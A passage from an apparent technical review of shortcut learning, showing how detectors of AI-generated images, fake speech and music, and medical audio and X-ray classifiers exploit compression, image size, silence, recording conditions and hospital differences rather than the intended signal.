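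In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) showed how common the problem was by comparing six collections from the research literature, including GenImage. In all six, the fakes are stored as PNGs and the photographs had been JPEG-compressed. The file names in one collection hide this because its JPEG photographs were re-saved as PNGs. Four collections combine photographs of many sizes with fakes in one to four fixed sizes. The other two resize every photograph to 256 × 256 to match the fakes, which can leave resizing traces in the photographs that the fakes lack.

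### Compressing the fakes, then the photographs

Grommelt and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50, a standard image network, for each generator, using that generator's fakes and a similar number of photographs. Each detector was nearly perfect on its own generator and poor on most others. When they compressed the test images at JPEG quality 95, a change most people would not notice, accuracy averaged over all pairs of training and test generators was 53.9%, where chance is 50%. The detectors still almost never labelled a photograph as fake, so with equal numbers of photographs and fakes, this accuracy means they caught only about 8% of the fakes.

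Either the detectors had learned the format, or compression had destroyed the generators' traces. To find out which, Grommelt and colleagues compressed photographs from FFHQ, a collection of faces stored without compression. Photographs contain no generator traces to destroy, yet the detector trained on Midjourney images classified more of them correctly as compression increased: 80.45% when uncompressed, 94.84% at quality 95, 98.93% at quality 90 and 100% at quality 60. A detector with this bias is also easier to evade, because ordinary re-saving can cause it to classify a fake as real.

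A detector that followed the format alone would have called every uncompressed photograph a fake and scored 0% rather than 80.45%. It would also have scored close to 100% on all eight generators in GenImage, since the format gives the right answer for each of them, but the detectors did not. They seem to have labelled an image as generated only when it lacked JPEG traces and also had something in common with the fakes they were trained on. For the Midjourney detector, that could have included size, since FFHQ's photographs, like Midjourney's images, are 1024 pixels square.

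Changing the photographs in the test set has a similar effect. In *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024), Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues tested ten published detectors on fakes paired with photographs from six collections. DIRE, a detector that measures how well a generator can reproduce an image, had an average AUC of 0.997 against the JPEG photographs of COCO and 0.455 against the uncompressed photographs of RAISE. Liu2022, a noise-based detector, fell from 0.939 to 0.399. On images from DALL·E 3 alone, it fell from 0.995 to 0.002, which means it rated almost every uncompressed photograph as more likely to be generated than almost every fake.

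Compression can't fully explain these gaps. RAISE's photographs also come from different cameras than COCO's and are much larger, and DIRE scored only 0.534 against photographs from a third collection, LSUN, even though those had been compressed.

### Size, and training on matched data

Image size can influence a detector because resizing leaves traces. ResNet-50 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so a 450-pixel photograph shrinks by about half, while a 256-pixel fake shrinks by only an eighth.

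To test whether detectors also relied on image size, Grommelt and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs by size and measured how often detectors classified them correctly. The original detectors were nearly perfect at every size because they could use JPEG traces. The researchers therefore tested detectors retrained on photographs of JPEG quality 96 and fakes compressed to the same quality. These made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the fakes they were trained on. The BigGAN detector classified most photographs correctly but failed on those with a side between 100 and 150 pixels, while the Midjourney detector did worse on large photographs. Small and large photographs may differ in other ways, and some size groups contained few images. But the sizes at which errors increased varied with the size of each generator's output, which a general weakness on small or unusual photographs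 would not explain.

Detectors trained on images of matched quality also coped better with compression:

| Compression of test images | Accuracy, original GenImage training | Accuracy, training at quality 96 only |
|---|---|---|
| Quality 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| Quality 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| Quality 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% |

These figures are averages over all pairs of training and test generators, so they include many tests on generators the detector was not trained on. The BigGAN detector classified every image as real at JPEG quality 95 before retraining, but afterwards it kept nearly all its accuracy down to quality 60.

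Matching the compression hardly changed how well the detectors transferred to other generators when the test images had no extra compression. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the JPEG cue to help with transfer because it is the same in every part of GenImage. They suggest two explanations but tested neither. Traces of the generator may survive changes such as resizing better than the JPEG cue does. Alternatively, a generator trained on JPEGs may imitate JPEG traces, and a biased detector may learn to tell real traces from that generator's imitation, a distinction that may not hold for other generators.

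Matching size as well as compression made a much larger difference. Grommelt and colleagues did this for the three generators with 512-pixel output, since most ImageNet photographs measure between 450 and 550 pixels on each side. They kept only photographs in that size range with a JPEG quality of 96, compressed the fakes to the same quality, and used equal numbers of photographs and fakes for each ImageNet subject. Although this cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.68% to 82.74% for ResNet-50, and from 74.09% to 85.83% for Swin-T, a transformer.

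Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion, however, lost about seven points of accuracy on Wukong, whose images are the same size. The shared size had probably raised their earlier score. The overall gain isn't due to size alone, because the new training set also balanced the subjects and the researchers cropped the images before resizing them.

### Biased collections since 2024

Researchers who use GenImage now often correct for its format. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compresses all of GenImage's fakes at JPEG quality 96, following what it calls established protocols. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) goes further with a new dataset in which every image has the same quantisation table. In *Combating Dataset Misalignment for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Real World*, Choi, Jung and Woo (2025) use "misalignment" for any difference in how real and fake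 images were encoded or transformed. They found it in widely used benchmarks and report that removing it made detectors more robust and better at generalising.

Several published detectors do badly on the corrected files. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, ran eight detectors on GenImage with its fakes compressed at quality 96. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on photographs and on fakes, was 50.3% for SAFE, 51.5% for NPR and 61.2% for AIDE, where chance is 50%. The best detector, DRCT, reached 84.7%. The eight had different training data, and a low score could also come from a lack of robustness, so we can't tell from these numbers alone which detectors had learned the format.

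Detectors can also rely on traces of other formats, such as WebP. In *Stay-Positive*, Rajan and Lee (2025) traced a weakness in two detectors to photographs from LSUN, a collection used to train both. LSUN's creators had compressed the photographs as WebP and then saved them as PNGs. The fakes had no WebP traces, so the detectors learned to treat those traces as a sign of a real photograph.

Rajan and Lee confirmed this by training one detector on photographs from LSUN and COCO and another on COCO alone. They tested both on 500 photographs and 500 Stable Diffusion images, applying WebP compression only to the fakes. The first detector got steadily worse as compression increased, while the one trained without LSUN was less affected. They point out that developers often won't know the history of their photographs, so they can't rely on filtering out the harmful ones.

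The training routine can also create a confound. One of the two detectors was trained on randomly cropped and shrunken images. The photographs were usually larger than the fakes, so the detector learned to associate shrinking with photographs and then struggled with shrunken fakes.

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026), the formats were the other way round, with JPEG marking the fakes. The researchers collected 169,751 photographs from marketplace reviews, which the hosting service had converted to WebP, and made 16,776 fakes, stored as JPEGs. They used a group-aware split, with all images of a product on the same side. Their best detector scored 0.9999 on PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing would score about 0.09 on this test set. When they re-encoded the test fakes as WebP, the score fell to 0.7254. The split kept products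 used in training out of the test set, but it couldn't reveal a cue shared by all products.

To check whether re-encoding had simply ruined the images, Kuturin and colleagues ran five public detectors on the same files. The detectors' scores changed by at most 0.07, some up and some down. This is weak evidence that the images were intact, because those detectors already did poorly on the collection. Two of the team's own models provide stronger evidence. The one built on PE-Core, a vision-language encoder, lost 0.274, while the one built on DINOv3, a self-supervised encoder, lost only 0.032. That fits the finding of Ramos and colleagues that vision-language encoders retain more information about how an image was processed, although the comparison uses only one training run of each model.

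A biased test set can also mislead researchers about a detector that was never trained on fakes. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, examined a method that passes an image through a generator's autoencoder, the part that converts images to a compact code and back. Generated images should change less than photographs in this process. They tested four versions of the method on 800 photographs and 700 fakes from GenImage. For one version, the AUC rose from 0.740 on the original files to 0.762 after compression at quality 50, so compression appeared to make fakes easier to detect.

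Zhou and Wang attribute the rise to the photographs already being JPEGs, so that further compression at first affected them less than the fakes. To test this, they re-encoded every file at quality 95 before applying the stronger compression. The rise shrank from 0.022 to 0.011. Almost all of the remainder came from BigGAN, whose AUC went from 0.879 to 0.979. They suspect that compression has an odd effect on BigGAN's small images, which the software has to enlarge. The other three versions of the method got worse under compression from the start and didn't show this misleading rise.

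The correction changed the trend under compression much more than it changed the basic scores, which moved by no more than 0.010. Resizing mattered far more in this audit. One version of the method had an AUC of 0.911 on BigGAN images when it resized all inputs and 0.528 when it read them at their original size.

Real and generated images can differ in compression even when both are stored as JPEGs. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a combination of detectors on 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 faces generated by StyleGAN, all stored as JPEGs of 1024 × 1024 pixels. The best single detector reached an AUC of 0.9961. After a reviewer asked about compression, the researchers examined the first 250 files of each class. The photographs all had the same quantisation table, and the fakes all had a different one with much finer steps. A program could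 have separated the classes using only the file headers.

Singh and colleagues conclude that they can't say how much of the 0.9961 comes from traces of the generator. The detector had not been trained on these files, so the difference in compression could help it only if it had already learned to associate coarser rounding with photographs. This is plausible because it was trained on images from an older generator, ProGAN, and the most widely used ProGAN training set pairs them with compressed photographs. But ProGAN and StyleGAN are related, so the detector may have recognised traces that both leave in their images.

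The same detector had an AUC of 0.456 on a second collection of 80 screenshots, a result compatible with chance. Taking a screenshot removes the difference in compression, but the screenshots also differ from the faces in subject and generator, so this result doesn't establish whether the detector relied on compression. Re-encoding both classes of faces identically and scoring them again could, but Singh and colleagues haven't done that.

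Size differences also persist in Chameleon, a benchmark of web images that researchers use as a realistic and difficult test. Its photographs and fakes are mostly JPEGs of the same quality, but *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) reports that all 14,863 photographs are exactly 500 pixels wide and only one of the 11,170 fakes is. A rule based on width alone would therefore make one mistake on the whole benchmark.

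The method used to make real and fake images the same size can change which detector looks better. On another benchmark, Synthbuster, Pandey matched large camera photographs to the size of the fakes by shrinking the photographs in one test and cropping them in another. With shrunken photographs, a detector trained without any generated images caught 4.4 percentage points more fakes than a rival trained on 162,000 generated images. With cropped photographs, it caught 9.7 points fewer than the rival.

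A difference in encoding doesn't always become a shortcut. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) trained several networks on real clips encoded with MPEG-4 Part 2 and generated clips encoded with H.264. They were about as accurate as networks trained only on H.264 clips, whichever codec the real test clips used. Only X3D showed a noticeable effect. Both codecs are lossy, so they may differ less than JPEG and PNG do, but the experiment doesn't establish why the codecs made so little difference.

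### How much evidence does compression destroy?

Compression removes some evidence of generation, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a detector relied on the format. *DailyBench* (2026) reports that detectors lose accuracy as compression gets stronger, especially between quality 90 and 50, and attributes this to the loss of fine detail that many of them use. Pandey's detectors provide cleaner evidence, because the real and generated images they were trained on had the same JPEG compression. Resizing an image once and re-saving it as a JPEG still lowered their accuracy by 19 to 27 percentage points, and so did a mild blur. A detector that relied more on what the image depicts lost at most eight points.

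The FFHQ experiment counters this objection for GenImage, since lost generator traces can't explain why compressed photographs became more likely to be classified as real. But the detector might have misclassified fine detail in some photographs as generator traces, and compression would then have corrected those mistakes by removing the detail. If so, compression would push images towards "real" however the classes had been stored during training. Two results suggest that this isn't the general explanation. The BigGAN detector largely stopped classifying compressed fakes as real once both classes had the same compression in training, and Ricker and colleagues found that DRCT's scores rose, towards "generated", as WebP compression increased.

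Rajan and Lee's pair of detectors supports the same conclusion. Both received the same compressed fakes, so lost evidence can't explain why the detector trained without LSUN performed better. Rajan and Lee also retrained the final layer of the two older detectors that had learned the WebP cue, so that no feature could count in favour of "real". This made both detectors much more robust to WebP compression, which shows that the useful traces had survived but the original detectors had given more weight to the misleading ones.

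Mild JPEG compression also leaves plenty of evidence that an image was generated. Chen and colleagues' detector, trained on photographs paired with closely matched generated copies, scored 95.5% on the same quality-96 files on which SAFE and NPR were near chance. In *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025), even slight JPEG compression made most of the tested detectors classify more fakes as real, but they detected more fakes as blurring increased. Blurring also removes fine detail, so the loss of detail alone doesn't explain why those detectors classified compressed fakes as real.

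Grommelt and colleagues' matched training improved results by 13.3 percentage points at quality 95. At quality 60, where compression is stronger, it improved them by only 4.5 points, and even the matched detectors were close to chance. A collapse in performance at quality 95 is therefore much stronger evidence of a shortcut than one at quality 60, where a detector without the bias might also fail.

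## Do audio classifiers hear the voice or the recording?

Audio files, like images, carry traces of codecs, resampling and devices. Classifiers can also use the silence around the sound of interest as a cue, which has no close counterpart in a photograph. Much of the evidence on audio shortcuts comes from experiments with silence, first in detectors of fake speech and later in medicine.

### Silence in fake speech

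ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in telling real speech from spoofed speech, and its 2019 dataset became a standard benchmark for detecting synthetic and converted voices. While training detectors on this dataset, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues noticed that the real recordings had much longer silences at the start and end than many of the fakes (*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, 2021). They then trained a small network on only the length of each recording's opening silence. Its equal error rate (EER) was 15.1%, where chance is 50%.

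Text-to-speech systems usually produce no silence around the words, because developers trim it from the training recordings. Silences of arbitrary length make training harder. The real speech came from VCTK, a corpus of English recordings, and kept its silences, which accounts for the difference.

Müller and colleagues also trained three larger networks on the audio itself. With the silence intact, the networks' EERs ranged from 5.9% to 8.3%. When the researchers trimmed the silence from both training and test audio, the EERs rose to between 26% and 27%. When they trained one network on intact audio and trimmed only the test audio, its EER rose from 7.35% to 35.32%. Adding the length of the silence as an extra input did not improve performance, probably because the networks were already extracting it from the audio.

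Some of the rise to 35.32% might reflect unfamiliar input, since that network was not trained on recordings without silence. But the networks trained on trimmed audio also did badly on the test set. They did much better on the development set, with EERs between 0.7% and 8.8%. The development set contains fakes from the same six methods as the training set, while most of the methods in the test set are new. Without the silence, the networks could apparently recognise fakes from familiar generators but not from unfamiliar ones. Silence had helped with unfamiliar generators because so many text-to-speech systems produce short silences.

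In the 2021 challenge, the organisers partly dealt with the problem by cutting opening and closing silences longer than 0.3 seconds, but only in the task on replayed recordings (Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *ASVspoof 2021*). The other two tasks, on telephone speech and on compressed audio from the web, did not include this step. Müller and colleagues' silence-length network had EERs of 19.9% and 17.4% on early versions of those tasks.

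The organisers had also hidden a check in all three tasks. They picked test recordings at random, removed everything that software classified as non-speech, and didn't tell the participants. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in a fuller analysis also called *ASVspoof 2021*, report that the ten best systems did worse on these recordings, and that performance dropped more on text-to-speech fakes than on voice conversion. Voice conversion starts from a real recording and keeps its pauses, so the length of the silence never separated it from real speech. Text-to-speech silences did differ in length from real ones, so the larger drop there is good evidence that the systems had been using silence length. The check didn't count towards the rankings, but researchers have since used these recordings as a separate test, for example in *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection*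 (2026).

The 2021 organisers passed real and fake speech through the same codecs, so compression no longer indicated whether speech was real or fake. The source of the real speech still strongly affected error rates. In the web-audio task, some real recordings came from VCTK, like those in the training data, and others came from two collections new to the challenge. The winning system's EER was 0.60% when it separated real VCTK speech from fakes in the new collections, but 23.39% when the real speech came from one of the new collections and the fakes came from all three sources. The system had little difficulty with unfamiliar fakes, so the unfamiliar real recordings must have caused the errors. A detector that had learned what VCTK recordings sound like would behave this way, although the real speech in the new collections may also have been harder to classify for other reasons.

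Testing on a different dataset doesn't always reveal this dependence. In *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets*, Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues (2026) traced the real speech in 39 datasets and found that many draw on the same few corpora, including VCTK. A new test dataset could therefore contain real speech with the same recording traits as the detector's training data. The researchers couldn't measure how much the datasets overlap because the documentation was incomplete.

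### Trimming the training audio, the test audio or both

Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, separated the effect of silence in training from its effect in testing. They used WavLM Base, a general-purpose speech encoder with 12 layers, and kept its weights frozen. For each layer they trained small classifiers on the 2019 data, either intact or without the opening and closing silence, and then tested each classifier on both kinds of audio. They counted as silence any sound more than 40 decibels below the loudest part of the recording. They also tested the classifiers on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures from public sources. For one version of the layer-4 classifier, the EERs were:

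| Training audio | Test audio | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 1.48% | 18.26% |
| Intact | Trimmed | 7.75% | 17.63% |
| Trimmed | Intact | 5.37% | 16.93% |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 5.99% | 15.08% |

For classifiers trained on intact audio, trimming the silence from the test audio raised the equal error rate (EER) on ASVspoof by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, across all layers and two ways of averaging a layer's output over time. For classifiers trained on trimmed audio, the same trimming raised the EER by only 0.1 to 4.1 points. The trimmed files therefore still contained most of the evidence that these classifiers used, while the classifiers trained on intact audio had relied on the silence.

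The silence cue failed on In-the-Wild because fakes there tend to open with more silence than real speech, whereas in ASVspoof they open with less. In the ASVspoof test set, the median opening silence is 0.77 seconds for real speech and 0.05 seconds for fakes. On In-the-Wild, it is 0.00 seconds for real speech and 0.24 seconds for fakes. A classifier that used only measurements of silence had an EER of 18.8% or 23.4% on ASVspoof, depending on how strictly the researchers defined silence. On In-the-Wild, such classifiers had EERs between 49.2% and 58.5%, no better than guessing and sometimes worse.

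The WavLM classifiers did much better than that on In-the-Wild, so they must have used other evidence too. Training and testing on trimmed audio lowered their errors on this dataset in most cases. But In-the-Wild has only 54 speakers in each class, which leaves an uncertainty of about five points either way, so the improvement at layer 4 could be due to chance. The improvement was clearer at several other layers.

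Trimming had very different effects on different kinds of fake. The EER for detecting one text-to-speech method rose from about 3–4.5% to 20–29%, while one voice-conversion method became slightly easier to detect. Trimming also changed the ranking of the layers, with layer 1 falling from sixth best of the twelve to worst. Comparisons of detection methods on the original benchmark therefore partly measure how well those methods use silence.

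Trimming does not completely remove the cue either. If a faint click comes before a pause, the software stops cutting at the click and leaves the pause in place. A classifier using only the silence left after trimming still had an equal error rate of about 33 to 36%. Elabid and Arar tried a much stricter threshold, but it removed more than half of a typical real recording and may have cut into quiet speech.

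The software that prepares the audio introduced a further artefact. Neural networks usually process recordings in batches of equal length, so developers pad the shorter ones with zeros. They often add an attention mask so that the later layers ignore the zeros. However, WavLM Base first rescales its input using an average and a spread computed over the whole file, including the zeros, so padding changes the representation of the speech. At layer 4, padding to four seconds changed the features by an average of 31% of their size for intact audio and 44% for trimmed audio. The mask reduced these figures to 15% and 34%.

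Trimming silence shortens a recording, so it also leads to more padding. A researcher who pads the files would change both at once and might attribute the whole effect to silence. Elabid and Arar avoided this by processing every file at its own length. Padding was at most a weak shortcut in this dataset, since the amount of padding alone gave equal error rates between 41.6% and 48.9%. Leaving it out didn't consistently improve the detectors.

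### Music in matched encoding

A detector can identify generated music by its export settings. The generator Riffusion exports every song as an MP3 at 192 kilobits per second, so a detector could learn that setting if the real music came in other formats. Genre can also be a confound if, say, the real tracks are mostly classical and the generated ones mostly pop and rap.

Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, designed their training data to avoid both problems. Many music generators compose a piece in a compressed code, then use a decoder to turn the code into sound. The researchers converted 25,000 real tracks into such codes and decoded them again, using several systems and settings to make nine reconstructions of each track. A reconstruction contains the same music as the original but has traces of the decoder. They stored each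 one at the original's bitrate and cut off frequencies above 16 kHz so that the detector couldn't rely on MP3's usual cutoff.

Their best detector was right 99.8% of the time. It also recognised 99.9% of 2,500 snippets of new music that MusicGen had generated from text prompts. But its accuracy fell when the researchers re-encoded the test audio at 64 kilobits per second, to 73.8% with MP3, 58.4% with AAC and 64.6% with Opus. Nearly all the errors were synthetic tracks that the detector classified as real, and it still recognised at least 99.3% of the real tracks. Averaged over the nine kinds of reconstruction, it detected about 49% of the synthetic tracks after MP3, 17% after AAC and 30% after Opus.

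Afchar and colleagues suggest that this happens because the detector responds to a decoder's traces and classifies audio as real when it finds none. In a separate experiment that supports this explanation, they trained a detector on one decoder at a time, without any re-encoding, and it usually classified the output of unrelated decoders as real. Compression could have the same effect by hiding the traces. If so, the detector lacks robustness to compression, whereas the image detectors with similar errors had learned a shortcut, treating compression as a sign of a photograph. Additional training on re-encoded audio restored the audio detector's accuracy.

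Even at the same bitrate, the originals and reconstructions may be encoded differently, because programs can implement MP3 in different ways, as they do JPEG. If the originals came from many programs and the reconstructions from one, traces of the encoding program could remain in the training data.

Other music collections don't have matched pairs. *MusicDET* (Han, Wang and Gui, 2026) uses SONICS, whose 48,090 real songs come from YouTube and whose generated songs come from two commercial services, Suno and Udio. A file's source therefore reveals its label. Their detector learns only from real music and flags anything to which its model assigns a low probability. This prevents it from learning the generators' export formats, but it may learn YouTube's compression as part of what real music sounds like, and could then flag a real song in another format. Han and colleagues convert all files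 to one sampling rate, which doesn't undo earlier compression.

### Diagnosis from recordings without speech

Medical researchers hope to detect neurological and psychiatric illness from a person's voice. The Pitt corpus, in which participants describe a picture to an interviewer, is the largest public collection of recordings for research on detecting Alzheimer's disease this way. One earlier classifier identified the patients with 94.2% accuracy.

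Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, trained wav2vec 2.0, another general-purpose speech network, on the corpus and got 97.2% accuracy on the full recordings. When they used only the stretches without speech, joined together so that the network no longer received the length of each pause directly, accuracy was 98.9%. They had kept one recording per participant, so the network couldn't have recognised anyone from the training set.

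In another experiment, they trained the network on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers'. It identified the participant's diagnosis from the interviewer's voice 83.1% of the time. Interviewers may speak differently to someone with dementia, which could explain part of this. But in a Mandarin collection with the same picture task, the figure was only 64.1%. Always answering "healthy" would score about 59% there, based on the collection's overall proportions.

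The researchers then reduced the steady background noise, adjusted every recording to the same peak volume and trained the networks again. The accuracy before and after was:

| Input | Pitt, original | Pitt, cleaned | Mandarin, original | Mandarin, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recording | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Participant's speech | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Silence | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% | 58.8% |

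Cleaning hardly changed the Mandarin results, so it probably didn't remove much useful evidence. The 63.1% for Pitt's silences may reflect no skill. The study had 168 patients and 99 healthy participants, and with those proportions a classifier that always answered "Alzheimer's" would be right 63% of the time. Liu and colleagues attribute the cue to background noise and other features of the recording environment, but they didn't identify its exact source.

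Two years earlier, Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022) had found a similar problem in research on dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech slurred or weak. Their paper, *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases to validate automatic dysarthric speech classification approaches*, examined two databases built to improve speech recognition, for which varied recording conditions can be useful. Other researchers had then used them to train classifiers that separate people with dysarthria from healthy speakers.

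Schu and colleagues estimated the ratio of speech to background noise in two datasets. In UA-Speech, the average was 3.7 decibels for healthy speakers and −7.6 for people with dysarthria. In TORGO, the averages were 2.1 and −4.0. A weak voice also lowers this ratio, so these figures alone don't prove that the rooms or microphones differed.

The researchers compared seven classifiers trained on speech with the same seven trained on the gaps. In TORGO, the classifier that was most accurate on the gaps classified 100% of speakers correctly from the gaps and 71.1% from speech. Four others were also more accurate on the gaps, by 20 to 29 percentage points. In UA-Speech, all seven were more accurate on the gaps, although several were already near 100% on speech. Each classifier was tested on a speaker absent from its training data, but this test doesn't reveal a recording difference shared by all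 the patients.

The exceptions used wav2vec 2.0. With the network frozen, accuracy was between 55% and 58% in both databases, whether the input was speech or gaps. Schu and colleagues point out that this network had been trained on a large amount of noisy speech and should be less sensitive to noise. That may be true, but it also detected little dysarthria. After further training, it reached 97.6% on the gaps in UA-Speech but only 57.8% on those in TORGO, perhaps because TORGO had too little audio to train it.

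### Five more tests, with mixed results

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for the same fault in five clinical collections, including TORGO. They trained a standard classifier on the full recordings, only the first second, or only the silence, and repeated each test after removing background noise. No speaker appeared in both training and test data. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so for that collection the classifier had to identify where the recording took place.

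They tried three sets of audio features, and the scores below are for the wav2vec 2.0 set. Each is a weighted F1 score. For each class, F1 combines the share of the classifier's answers for that class that are right with the share of the class's members that it finds. The weighted score averages these results, with larger classes counting more. A perfect score is 1.

| Collection and task | Speakers | First second | Full | Silence | Full, denoised | Silence, denoised |
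|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, dysarthria | 15 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ, depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS, recording site | 128 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's | 37 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Neurovoz, Parkinson's | 112 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

UCLASS provides the clearest evidence that silence can identify a recording site. The score on silence was 0.89 and fell to 0.66 after denoising. TORGO's score fell similarly, which fits the earlier study. Its most influential features related to loudness, which depends on the microphone's position and settings as well as on the voice. But equalising the loudness didn't remove the problem. With a different set of features, the score on silence was still 0.92.

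On MDVR-KCL, by contrast, the score was 0.74 on full recordings and only 0.46 on silence, as we would expect if the classifier were using speech. Scores on Neurovoz were also higher with speech, but by a smaller margin. Neurovoz's creators report that they recorded everyone with the same equipment in the same conditions, which may have helped.

The depression results are less informative. The classifier scored 0.74 on all three inputs, which Jouaiti and Ma count as a sign of confounding. But only 66 of the 275 participants were depressed, so a classifier that always predicted "not depressed" would score about 0.66 if the test set had the same proportions. The three equal scores are not far above that, so they could also mean that the classifier learned little from any of the inputs.

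Jouaiti and Ma argue that a recording's first second usually contains little speech from the participant. This is true of TORGO and DAIC-WOZ, where about 85% of recordings had no speech in that second. In Neurovoz, though, 90% of recordings did, so its first-second score of 0.72 isn't evidence of a shortcut.

The small number of speakers limits all of these comparisons. The researchers tested on about a fifth of the speakers, three people in TORGO and seven or eight in MDVR-KCL, so a few unusual voices can change a score considerably. With another set of features, the score on MDVR-KCL's silence rose from 0.52 to 0.87 after denoising, while the score on its full recordings fell from 0.87 to 0.73. Recording noise can't easily explain why silence would be more informative after denoising, but a tiny test set could. Jouaiti and Ma say their study doesn't identify the sources of the cues or show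 that all the classifiers' success comes from confounds.

### When silence is legitimate evidence

Silence can be a legitimate signal for a classifier. People with Alzheimer's disease often pause to search for words, so the number and length of their pauses can be a symptom. Silence may also help to detect fake speech. Müller and colleagues point out that silence in a real recording contains faint room noise and traces of the microphone, which a speech synthesiser may not reproduce perfectly. They object to the uneven length of the silences in ASVspoof, but would allow a detector to use what the silences contain.

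The replay task in ASVspoof 2021 supports this distinction. In this task, an attacker plays a recording of someone's voice through a loudspeaker, which doesn't change the length of the pauses. The detectors still did worse when the organisers removed the non-speech, so the sound within the pauses had probably helped them. Traces of the loudspeaker and the second room are part of what a replay detector should find. But the organisers warn that an attacker can easily cut out the silence, so a detector shouldn't depend on it.

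Pauses can't explain the Pitt result. Noise reduction and volume adjustment don't change the number or length of the pauses, yet they lowered the accuracy on silence from 98.9% to about what a classifier would get by always giving the same answer. Joining the silent stretches might have left audible seams that revealed how often someone paused, but cleaning wouldn't have removed those seams. The network must have relied on something that the cleaning removed or weakened, most likely the background sound.

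The evidence from the other clinical collections is less conclusive. Software that separates speech from silence can make mistakes, and may make more with patients. If it labels weak or slurred speech as silence, the supposed silence will contain signs of the disorder.

Several experiments could separate a symptom from a recording cue. Researchers could keep the timing of each person's pauses but fill every pause with the same background noise. A classifier that still worked on the pauses alone would have to be using their timing. Researchers could also test the classifier on sound recorded in the room before the participant arrived. That sound contains no symptoms, so any success would come from the recording conditions. The most convincing experiment would be to record patients and healthy participants in random order, in the same room with the same equipment. For fake speech, Müller and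 colleagues recommend giving real and fake recordings the same range of silence lengths.

### COVID-19 in a cough

Matching the participants is another way to test a medical classifier. Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported that they could detect COVID-19 from recordings of coughs and voices. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues tested this claim in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening over simple symptoms checkers* (2024), using recordings from 67,842 people in the UK with PCR test results, 23,514 of whom had tested positive.

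Their classifier had an AUC of 0.846 before they adjusted for differences between the groups. When they compared infected and uninfected people who were alike in other measured ways, such as reported symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.619. Chance is 0.5, so about two thirds of the apparent skill disappeared. Reported symptoms alone predicted infection better than the audio classifier did.

The confound came mostly from differences between the participants rather than between the recordings. Participants came from the national testing programme and a survey of the general population, and those with COVID-19 were more likely to have symptoms than those without it. A classifier could therefore score well by detecting that someone sounded ill, whatever the cause.

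COVID-19 does cause coughs and hoarse voices, so a classifier that detects them has found a real effect of the disease. Matching on symptoms is still reasonable, because a short questionnaire provides the same information without a recording. The link between sounding ill and having COVID-19 also depends on who takes part, and it would be much weaker in a clinic where every patient has a cough and most have a cold.

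## Do medical image models recognise the disease or the hospital?

The COVID-19 cough recordings differed mainly in who took part, but in medical image collections, patients and equipment usually vary together, because each hospital has its own scanners and procedures and treats its own mix of patients. A model that recognises the hospital can therefore estimate how likely a disease is without using any sign of the disease itself.

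### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) made the problem widely known in radiology with *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a standard image network, DenseNet-121, on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept all of a patient's X-rays on the same side of the split. The Indiana X-rays served as an external test. The AUCs for pneumonia were:

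| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test, far above any other result. But on Mount Sinai's images alone, it beat the model trained only there by just 0.003, and on the other hospital's images it did no better than the model trained only on those.

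The explanation lies in the pneumonia rates, which were 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. AUC compares pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, and in most pairs the X-ray with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. The shares below are approximate and follow from the study's published test results:

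| X-ray with pneumonia | X-ray without pneumonia | Share of pairs | Ranking by hospital only | Ranking by hospital, then by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 74% | right | right |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18% | tie, counts half | right 80.5% of the time |
| NIH | NIH | 6% | tie, counts half | right 73.3% of the time |
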